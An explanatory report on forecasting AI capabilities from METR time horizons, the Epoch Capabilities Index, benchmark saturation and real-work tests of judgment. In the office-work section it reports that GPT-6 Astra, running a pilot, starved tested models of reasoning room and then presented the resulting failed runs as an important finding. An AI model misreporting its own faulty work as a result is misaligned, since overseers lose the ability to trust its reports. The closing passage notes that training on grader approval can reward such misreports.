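METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite, and had estimated the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of tasks across the whole suite lacked valid measurements. The human times are therefore least reliable at the task lengths that matter most for the latest models.

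METR responds that such errors affect the level of the trend more than its slope. If a group of long tasks is easier than its ratings suggest, every model that attempts them looks better, and the line moves up without becoming much steeper. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less stable, since a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

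METR leaves out failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length, so a hard task that only the fastest workers finish looks shorter than it would be for a typical professional. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for these failures raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

Errors of this size have a modest effect on forecast dates. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the fast rate and eight at the old one. Even a tenfold error would move the dates by one to two years. A bias that grew with task length would be more serious, because it could change the estimated doubling time. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make long tasks look too short, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

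The November suite reduces the shortage of long tasks, but the human times for the new tasks are also estimated. Having four people each do a month-long task would take 668 hours, about a quarter of all the human working time in the original study. A year-long task would take 8,000 hours, more than three times the study's total. METR also can't create long tasks by stringing short ones together, because it counts solving a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. As horizons approach a work year, the trend will increasingly depend on people's estimates of how long projects take.

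### Newcomers as the human baseline

The professionals METR pays are skilled but new to the project, which makes the tasks look longer than they would be for someone who works on it every day. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the code's maintainers to fix a small set of real issues in METR's own software.

The contractors' times predicted the AI models' success well, but the models did worse than the maintainers' times predicted. METR therefore recommends defining a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. That comparison is fair because the model also starts with no background on the project.

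Employers may care more about how long a task would take a maintainer, however. If the same ratios hold for longer tasks, a 40-hour horizon in contractor time is two to eight hours in maintainer time. Reaching a work month in maintainer time would then take 2.3 to 4.2 more doublings than reaching one in contractor time, which adds 8 to 15 months at the fast rate and 16 to 29 at the old one. The delay would be shorter if models could learn a project's history from its documents and code, in which case contractor time would no longer be the right comparison.

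### Whether every doubling is equally hard

A straight line on METR's graph suggests steady progress only if each doubling of task length represents a similar increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the successes and failures of 26 models, instead of assuming it rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly increased between about 2 and 30 minutes, but rose close to linearly outside that range. So going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

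This weakens one piece of evidence for acceleration. GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes in 2023 was in the flat region, and models had left that region by early 2025. Some of the fast growth measured from 2023 onward may come from that region being easy to cross. That cannot explain the growth from 2 to 40 hours, which lies outside the region. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself.

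Nobody knows whether moving from week-long to month-long tasks will be as easy as some earlier increases in task length or as hard as others, because few measured tasks are that long. At any length, the time a task takes people is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* mentions simple spatial puzzles among the tasks that AI finds unusually hard, while other tasks that would take people extremely long are quick for AI.

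### The cost of running models

METR's time horizons are not adjusted for how much compute a model uses on a task. A developer could therefore extend a model's horizon by letting it reason for longer, and part of the trend may reflect increases in compute per task. AXRP episode 47 (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein, discusses whether this explains the progress.

Rising costs alone do not make the trend misleading, because longer tasks also cost more when people do them. Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour. A model with a two-hour horizon costs $10 to run on a two-hour task, and its successor, with an eight-hour horizon, costs $100 to run on an eight-hour task. The cost per run has risen tenfold, but it is still well below the $800 the expert would charge for the longer task.

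If costs keep growing faster than horizons, AI would eventually become more expensive than the expert. If every fourfold increase in the horizon keeps raising the cost tenfold, a 128-hour task would cost $10,000, compared with $12,800 for the expert. A 512-hour task would cost $100,000, almost twice as much as the expert. A model that fails half the time is more expensive still, because someone has to check its work and pay for second attempts.

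This has more effect on definitions of human-level AI that limit cost or compute, as HLMI, LEAP's definition and the Automated Coder all do. For these definitions, the relevant horizon is the length of task a model can complete within the budget, which could grow more slowly than the horizon METR publishes.

### Other kinds of work

METR has applied the method to other domains and found similar exponential growth, but from very different starting points. It expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so there is no single horizon for AI in general.

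If horizons grow at the same rate in every domain, those with shorter horizons will reach a given level later. A domain whose horizon is 100 times shorter than software's is 6.6 doublings behind, or two years at the fast rate and nearly four at the old one. Forecasters whose definition requires AI to master every occupation, as LEAP's does, should therefore start from the horizon in the slowest domain. Those forecasting when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive have better reason to use METR's figures, since many of METR's tasks involve machine learning and software, though choosing good research questions is a different skill.

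### No agreed horizon for human-level AI

Even a perfectly measured trend would not give a date for AGI, because forecasters disagree about how long a horizon AGI requires. The case for one month draws on a 2023 proposal by the researcher Richard Ngo, who defined a one-month AGI as an AI that outperforms most experts given a month to do a task. He argued that it would surpass people at writing large applications, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. Kwa and colleagues also use one month, but they caution that a one-month horizon on software tasks is not a one-month AGI. Ngo's definition covers far more kinds of work and requires the AI to outperform most experts, while a 50% horizon allows it to fail half the time.

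Other thresholds are just as defensible. Someone who takes human-level work to mean running a major research programme might require a ten-year horizon, or 20,000 hours. That is nine doublings from 40 hours, and it would arrive around May 2029 at the fast rate and at the end of 2031 at the old one. Choosing ten years instead of a month makes the date about two years later if the current pace continues, and four years later if growth returns to its earlier rate. The AI Futures Project's doubt is harder to accommodate, because if no finite horizon is enough for an Automated Coder, an exponential trend gives no date and the forecast depends entirely on when and how sharply the curve bends upward.

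## Combining many benchmarks into one capability scale

METR's time horizons come from a single organisation's tasks, mostly in software. Other benchmarks cover more kinds of ability, but few last long enough to show a trend. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and in 2026 some lasted only months.

### Saturation in practice

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests, built around his definition of intelligence as learning efficiency, consist of unfamiliar puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private puzzles in the first version scored 97% and 98%. Each puzzle in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, was solved by at least two untrained members of the public.

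In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) reported that the best commercial model it had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, and the winner of its public competition scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later the competition's winner scored 91.25% and three other teams passed 85%.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, puts the AI into small games without explaining the rules or the goal. Scores rose even faster.

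| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Frontier models at launch | Under 1% | |
| About 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Opus 4.8's June score on ARC-AGI-3 was the highest at the time, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and Fable 5 later reached 88%. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* described both benchmarks as saturated.

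Scores on a benchmark usually follow an S-shaped curve. They stay near zero for a while, climb steeply and then level off. The early, flat scores are little help in predicting when the climb will come. Suppose the best ARC-AGI-3 score in March was 0.5%. A forecaster in June who expected scores to keep rising by the same number of percentage points each month would have predicted that models would take ten years to reach 62.7%, but Astra reached it in three months. An S-shaped curve through the March and June scores gives February 2027, or August 2027 if the March score was really 0.8%.

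The date a benchmark saturates is also hard to interpret, because it depends on how difficult the designers made the test. When they release a harder version, scores drop to near zero even though no model has got worse.

Astra's adapted setup kept the model's reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported in July that the same two features tripled GPT-5.6's score. The adapted setup cost $19,000 to run, compared with $26,000 for the standard one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In log-odds, the gap between Astra's scores on the two setups is larger than the rise on the standard setup between June and September.

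### How the index joins benchmarks

Epoch AI's answer to saturation is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that it fits to many benchmarks at once. The method comes from Ho and colleagues, who assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows this equation:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope, α_b, sets how quickly scores rise with ability, and it is steeper when the benchmark's questions are closer to each other in difficulty.

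The fitting procedure has to work out all three quantities from the scores alone, which it can do only if some models have taken more than one benchmark. Suppose that four models have taken an easy test, a hard test or both:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 27% | Not taken | −1 |
| Q | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| R | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| S | Not taken | 88% | 3 |

We fix the scale by giving the easy test a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A model's ability is then the log-odds of its score on that test, which is −1 for P, 1 for Q and 2 for R. R scores 50% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty equals R's ability, 2. Between Q and R, ability rises by 1 while the log-odds on the hard test rise by 2 (from −2 to 0), so the hard test's slope is 2. Model S scores 88% on the hard test, or log-odds of 2. Dividing by the slope puts S one unit above the test's difficulty,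 at 3. P and S have never taken the same test, but we can compare them through Q and R, which took both, and find that they are four units apart.

Real scores never fit this neatly, so Ho and colleagues look for the values that best fit all of them. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and left out models with three scores or fewer. Some of the links between benchmarks are easy to see in Epoch AI's data. The original GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, which contains competition problems. GPT-5 scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 25% on the easier tiers of FrontierMath. OTIS Mock AIME therefore helps to connect GSM8K, which GPT-4 had almost saturated, with the easier tiers of FrontierMath, on which GPT-4 would have scored close to zero.

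The scale has no maximum, and the size of a point is arbitrary. Epoch AI set it by scoring Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every model's score can shift a little when Epoch AI adds new results, because it refits the whole index. By June 2026 the index used 41 benchmarks, and Anthropic had its own internal version.

No single number can describe everything a model can do. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall ability predicted and worse on one that involved images. But using a single number works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation explained 81% of the variation on average. Ability on this scale also explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, while the individual benchmarks with enough data to compare explained a median of 62%.

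### The trend and its change of pace

Ho and colleagues found that the best models' ability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). On the published scale, that is about 13 points a year, a little more than half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, just before Astra came out, show a similar pace since that study.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
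|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

In the 13 months after GPT-5's release, the top score rose by 12.5 points. The rate Ho and colleagues published in December 2025 implied a rise of 14, so their linear trend has been reasonably accurate in its first year.

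The pace had changed before that. When Ho and colleagues fitted a breakpoint to the data, the best fit was April 2024, when progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This was weak evidence on its own, because the same procedure reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data with perfectly steady progress. The speed-up in the real data, a factor of 1.95, also fell just short of their threshold of two.

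Later work gives the change more support. In April 2026 Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of the record and checked how well each predicted the following six months. The best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the models before them. The index made a one-off jump with the first reasoning models and rose faster afterward. In the September 2026 data, it rises 14 points a year for reasoning models, compared with 6 for earlier ones.

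Epoch AI first described the change as an increase from 8 points a year before April 2024 to 15 points a year afterward. That comparison includes models from as far back as December 2021, whose scores are very uncertain. The newer comparison starts with GPT-4 and groups models by type.

Progress on one measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine learning problems on which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that this is because companies have not trained their models for such restricted conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change.

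### Extending the line to 2033

Epoch AI's trend line reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% range of 166 to 176. At 14 points a year, the index would reach 254 at the start of 2033. That 84-point rise is three and a half times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

It is hard to say what a model scoring 254 could do. It would be expected to score close to 100% on every benchmark now in the index, but so would a much weaker model. Time horizons are no better as a guide. When Epoch AI launched the index, each doubling of METR's time horizon corresponded to a gain of about 5 points. At that rate, a gain of 84 points would mean almost 17 doublings, which would turn a 40-hour horizon into more than 2,000 years of work. Nobody could set a task that long, and the relationship is based on models that could do at most a few hours of work.

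Nor does any point on the scale mark human level. A forecaster has to choose one, and the choice matters more than the slope's margin of error:

| Score chosen as human level | At 14 points a year | At 6 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | September 2027 | September 2028 |
| 200 | February 2029 | Start of 2032 |
| 250 | September 2032 | May 2040 |

Testing people on the same benchmarks would not settle which row to use. The index works because AI models have similar patterns of strengths, so a model that is better at one test is usually better at the rest. People have a different pattern. An ordinary adult can solve ARC-AGI puzzles that the best models of 2025 could not, but would get almost nothing right on FrontierMath, where GPT-5 could solve some of the problems. The adult's average standing relative to GPT-5 would therefore depend on how many tests of each kind Epoch AI happened to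 include.

Extending the straight line also assumes that the inputs keep growing as they have. Ho and colleagues found that ability rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute when algorithms stay the same, so a steady gain in points requires effective compute to multiply by the same factor every year. If growth in effective compute fell from 24-fold to 2.5-fold a year at the start of 2030, as in the slowest compute scenario above, the index would then gain about 4 points a year instead of 14. It would be at 224 at the start of 2033 and would not reach 250 until 2039.

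The line is more useful for shorter-term, narrower questions. It can help predict when models will saturate a benchmark whose difficulty is already well measured. It can also give early warning of a change in the pace of progress. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling of that pace within two or three months, but false alarms were frequent, so a forecaster would want other evidence before acting on an alarm.

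### Whether the steps are equal

Progress has accelerated if AI gained more ability in one year than in the year before. We can compare those gains only if the scale has equal steps, so that one point near the top represents the same amount of ability as one point near the bottom. Exam marks usually lack this property, unlike degrees Celsius. A pupil whose mark rises from 40% to 50% and then to 60% gains ten points each time, but the second gain may have taken far more learning than the first.

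Sceptics argue that no measure of AI capability has equal steps. In the ECI, the size of a step depends on the S-shaped function that Ho and colleagues chose. With that function, on a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% is one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% is two. Other S-shaped functions would fit the scores about as well but give somewhat different distances between models, which would hardly change the models' order but might change the shape of the trend.

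The choice of scale can greatly affect how fast AI seems to improve. METR's time horizons rise exponentially while the ECI rises linearly, yet they largely describe the same progress, since each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a fixed number of ECI points. If hours were the true measure of ability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (5.3 hours) to Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours) would be larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Few people would accept that, but the data don't show that ECI points are the right unit either.

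The 2024 acceleration might come from the benchmarks themselves. Many of those released since then test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills that companies have trained reasoning models for. Adding these tests gives those skills more weight in the index, so a model that improves mainly in them will climb faster even if progress across all kinds of work is steady. The newer benchmarks also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. METR's acceleration may not be independent confirmation, because its suite combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and progress sped up at about the point where models had finished the short ones. WeirdML, a single benchmark that doesn't combine task sets in this way, shows no acceleration.

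Epoch AI replies that the scale is linear in the sense that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. It accepts that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the score. But "impressive" has no independent measure, so this comes close to defining the steps as equal. In tests from April 2026, Epoch AI addressed a narrower concern, that progress looks faster because companies now release models more often. It prepared the data in four ways, including one that filled in the days between releases, and found the acceleration in all four. All four used the same scale, so they cannot show whether its steps are equal.

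Some evidence depends only on how the models rank, so stretching or squeezing the scale would not change it. GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release, whereas no later model has led for much more than three months. However, more companies were competing by the time those later models came out, which would shorten each lead even if the frontier advanced at a constant pace.

To date a milestone, forecasters need a scale on which past progress has been regular enough to predict what came next, even if the steps on that scale are not equal gains in ability. METR's time horizon would take three years to reach a work-month if it kept growing by about 3.5 hours a month, its recent rate, but only seven months if it followed the doubling trend. Past horizons fit the doubling trend far better, which is a good reason to prefer it. The ECI's straight-line trend has the same kind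 of support, but from a much shorter record.

The sceptics' argument therefore weakens claims such as "AI is improving twice as fast as it used to" more than it weakens forecasts of when a model will pass a particular test. It also weakens long extrapolations, because two scales that agree closely over the range of existing models can differ widely beyond it, and a forecast for 2033 lies far outside that range.

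### Weak links between benchmarks

Costa instead questions whether the published results can be joined at all. Besides gaps in compute estimates, the audit of 62 models found that METR had published time horizons for only 26, all of them closed. Only seven models had both a compute estimate and a time horizon. A forecaster estimating how time horizon changes with compute therefore has only seven data points, and they don't represent the field because they include no open-weight models.

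Costa also compared METR's old and new task suites, using the seven models with time horizons on both. Each doubling on the old suite corresponded to 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), so changing suites affects the trend's slope as well as its level. With no change in the models, this would shorten a doubling time of 165 days to about 137, which is most of the drop to 131 that METR found when it changed suites. Plotting old results followed by new ones as a single line would show an acceleration that came partly from the change in tasks.

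The relationship between scores on the exam-style benchmark MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, depends on how the analyst transforms the scores. Across the six models tested on both, log-odds gave a slope of 0.98, which suggests that MMLU-Pro simply shifts the scale. Plain percentages gave a slope of 1.3, and logarithms gave almost 2. Costa notes that MMLU-Pro also tests different skills, so there may be no exactly right transformation.

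Six or seven models are too few to measure such distortions well. Costa calculates that the comparisons could reliably detect a stretch only if it were about 25% or larger, and that detecting a 10% stretch would take 23 to 31 models tested on both versions. The audit is also a selected sample, and METR supplied 73% of its quantitative results, so it is better evidence about METR's measurements than about benchmarks in general.

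The ECI avoids the simplest form of this mistake because it doesn't place old and new results end to end. It estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, so a test that stretches the scale gets a steeper slope. It also draws on many more sources than METR's tasks. But it still depends on the benchmarks having enough models in common, and the average model in the original study had scores on only about seven of the 38 benchmarks. In the worked case above, if Q had scored 27% on the hard test instead of 12%, the estimated slope would have been 1 instead of 2, and S's estimated ability would have been 4 instead of 3, with no change in S's own score.

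The newest and hardest benchmarks have the weakest links to the rest of the scale, since few models have done well on them. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult these tests are. This affects the part of the scale forecasters most need, at and just above the level of the best current models. Testing some older models on every new benchmark, as Costa's argument implies, would help only where those models score above zero. A better solution is to include some easier questions in each new test, so that it overlaps with earlier ones.

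Ho and colleagues estimate ability without using compute or release dates, so the shortage of compute data does not affect the ECI's trend, but it makes the trend harder to explain. Their estimate of how much ability rises with compute comes from three families of Llama models. Each 2.7-fold increase in compute added 0.12 units of ability in the newest family, compared with 0.18 and 0.20 in the older two. A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow after 2028 needs this estimate to work out how much the trend will slow, but it is among the least certain numbers in the calculation.

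## Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

Time horizons and the ECI are both based mainly on tasks that a computer can score. Forecasters who use them to date human-level AI therefore assume that progress on these tasks predicts progress on work that requires judgment, where nobody can simply check the answer.

The way researchers pick benchmark tasks makes it riskier to assume that benchmark gains carry over to real work. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) says that it, like most benchmark developers, mostly creates tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within one or two years. Models tend to master these tasks quickly because they could nearly do them already. Ordinary jobs also include tasks that models are much further from being able to do. When METR applied its method to operating a computer by looking at the screen, time horizons were 40 to 100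 times shorter than for software, partly because of the models' poor vision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

### Tests of judgment

Kinniment and colleagues included a few judgment tasks in METR's November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

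METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Two ratings on such a coarse scale show improvement but not how fast it is. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish, and Faisal notes that METR has only a few such tasks.

In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved. On a more open-ended research task, however, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritise. METR (2026) later found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

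*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can recognise a good research idea. For each of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, the model must pick the one that experts preferred. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Wang (2026) repeated the test in November, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two newer models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and Astra scored lower.

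With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so even the original 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. The rerun is therefore weak evidence that models got worse, but it provides no evidence that they improved, even though the newer models were much stronger at mathematics and programming.

### Office work and freelance projects

Epoch AI tests models on work its own staff do. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI marked the results against a rubric listing what it would expect from an employee. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if a person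 had submitted it.

The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment. In a pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to reason that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's house style but produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one.

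The next round included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest ECI scores. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

A model that scores 65% may still be far from able to do the job. Suppose a task has ten rubric items and a model's chance of meeting each is independent of the others. At 65% per item, it gets all ten right about once in 75 attempts. At 90% it succeeds about a third of the time, and at 97% about three-quarters. Usefulness can therefore stay low for a long time and then rise quickly. Epoch AI has already removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step.

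Tests of paid work give very different results depending on the tasks. OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in 2025, uses assignments from 44 occupations. Professionals compare the AI's work with a person's without knowing which is which. The best model at launch matched or beat the person on just under half of the assignments. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields. In its early results, according to a reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to an acceptable standard and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. Poor quality accounted for 45.6% of the failures, and incomplete or malformed files for 35.7%.

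Both sets of results predate the models of 2026, so they are a poor guide to current ability. But they come from the same generation of models, so the gap between them shows how much the choice of tasks matters. GDPval gives the model a self-contained brief, usually for a document such as a report or a spreadsheet. Many freelance projects require a finished product, such as a video or a 3D design, and a model that cannot inspect its own work properly will miss obvious faults.

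In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing fields by their share of the economy, as they say GDPval does, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from 11 fields where they expect advanced models to matter most, including chip design, law and AI research. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was weak at software engineering. GDPx leaves out government and real estate, so it is more relevant to forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher than to forecasting AGI under LEAP's much broader definition.

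OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports how agents perform on its employees' own tasks. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents completed without human help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Performance varied widely even within programming: the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

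### Experiments that measure uplift

Researchers can also measure how much faster people work when given AI. METR's best-known trial of this kind, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), is now mainly of historical interest. In the trial, 16 developers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and the researchers chose at random whether AI was allowed for each task. Developers took 19% longer when it was allowed. They had expected AI to make them faster and still believed afterwards that it had, which is a reason to be cautious about the productivity gains that staff report in surveys.

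By February 2026 newer models were speeding developers up, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). The follow-up trial found an uplift of 1.04 for newly recruited developers and 1.2 for those who had taken part before, which is the range Kokotajlo took into account. METR thinks the true figure was higher, because some developers expected AI to help and so declined to join or kept certain tasks out of the study.

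Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. With AI, she does five of them three times as fast and the other five 10% faster. If she keeps the first five out of the study, METR will measure an uplift of 1.1. Across all ten tasks she needs 6.2 hours instead of ten, so her real uplift is 1.6. Many developers had also started running several AI agents at once, so the time they took to finish one task no longer showed how much they got done.

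METR's November pilot, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), instead gave all participants the same task, so nobody could hold back the tasks that suited AI best. Participants were randomly assigned either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of working time, not counting time spent waiting for an agent, to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model (training it further for a particular purpose). Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

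The pilot compared two models and had no group working without AI, so 1.8 is the speedup from Fable 5 relative to Opus 4.6, not relative to working without AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, then Fable 5 made them 2.7 times as fast. The part of uplift above 1 would have grown from 0.5 to 1.7 in the roughly four months between the two releases, doubling about every two and a quarter months, compared with the five months that Kokotajlo's forecast assumes.

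This result should not replace Kokotajlo's figure, because the participants had a single number to improve and they or the AI could check progress at any time by running the script. The difference between the models might be much smaller in a similar experiment where people had to choose a research question.

### Where checking is easy

AI can already do very large tasks when it can check its own work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes giving AI agents two software projects that might each take people 3 to 30 years. With one or two hours of human guidance at the start and occasional reminders, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each. One of the programs matched or nearly matched a large commercial product in some respects, though it had bugs and lacked some features. The code was low quality.

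The agents' judgment was often poor. They set bad priorities and tended to stop before trying anything difficult. But an agent can write tests for its program, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat for as long as its budget lasts, so a bad decision delays the project without ruining it.

Easy checking therefore helps twice, because developers can use the scores in training and the agent can use them while it works. A Redwood Research author thinks the second benefit is especially important. The author sees a much bigger difference between tasks an agent can check itself and tasks only its trainers can check than between tasks only trainers can check and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. In March 2026 the author estimated that the 50% horizon on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas was between a month and several years, about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks.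 The author had previously expected it to be four times longer.

Agents did much worse on a research task that involved improving something experts had already optimised. They made perhaps as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. They were bad at finding promising ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

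Mathematics shows how far AI can go when its work can be checked reliably. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), mathematicians and AI resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

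These results suggest that AI can do more than check large numbers of possibilities. djbinder finds that counterexamples, which a search can sometimes turn up, made up only a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Writing a long proof requires repeatedly deciding which intermediate results to aim for and which approaches to abandon. AI must have learned to make some of these decisions well, at least in mathematics.

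Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems and published solutions or partial progress on 372 of them, or 9%. Somebody else had chosen the problems for the model, and a failed attempt did little harm. The result is remarkable in mathematics, where people or computers can find the good proofs and discard the rest. A consultant whose advice was sound 9% of the time would be useless to clients who couldn't tell which advice to follow.

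### The case that judgment is on the same curve

This evidence may mean that judgment improves at about the same rate as checkable skills but reaches any given level later. The improvement in evaluation design between 2025 and Opus 5.5 fits this reading, as does Kwa and colleagues' earlier finding that models improved at similar rates on clean and messy software tasks. Epoch AI's chart-making task may be the first of many that models master in this way.

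Models may also need less judgment than people to do the same job. Redwood Research describes getting AI to complete parts of fairly straightforward research projects that might take a person a day to a few weeks. The author often compensated for the AI's poor choices by having it work more thoroughly than a person would, including on many things of little value. This becomes practical for larger projects as AI labour gets cheaper.

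The length of the delay depends on how it is measured. Redwood Research estimated in early 2026 that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and did not think the gap was growing rapidly. In November, Naam compared similar models at 80% reliability and found a 33-fold gap for OpenAI and a 41-fold gap for Google. The gap is probably smaller at 50% reliability. OpenAI's 46% success rate suggests a 50% horizon of a little under three hours on its own tasks, about one-fourteenth of the 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks.

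If Naam's ratios stayed constant, AI time horizons on real work would trail those on METR's tasks by five to five and a half doublings. That is a delay of about a year and a half at METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, or about three years at the older rate of seven months. A forecaster could then use METR's trend and add a fixed delay to every date.

### The case that judgment needs better feedback

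Judgment may instead lag because developers have no good way to train it. A program can score a proof immediately, but it may take a year or more to learn whether a research direction was good. Reinforcement learning needs many scores, and developers can't wait that long for each one.

The flat results on TASTE fit this reading. Redwood Research also finds that what it calls taste does not transfer well from one field to another. If so, training a model on mathematics will do little to improve its judgment about biology or marketing, and most improvement will have to come from pretraining. The Redwood author thinks pretraining is advancing perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI overall.

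Companies could pay experts for more feedback. If an expert charges $100 for the hour it takes to grade a research plan, 100,000 grades cost $10 million, a small sum for companies that spend billions on training data. But training on these grades rewards a model for whatever impresses the grader. A grader in a hurry might have praised Astra's "finding" about the runs that returned no answer. Experts can teach a model to avoid faults they recognise, but this doesn't give the model better judgment than theirs, and many of their grades will be wrong.

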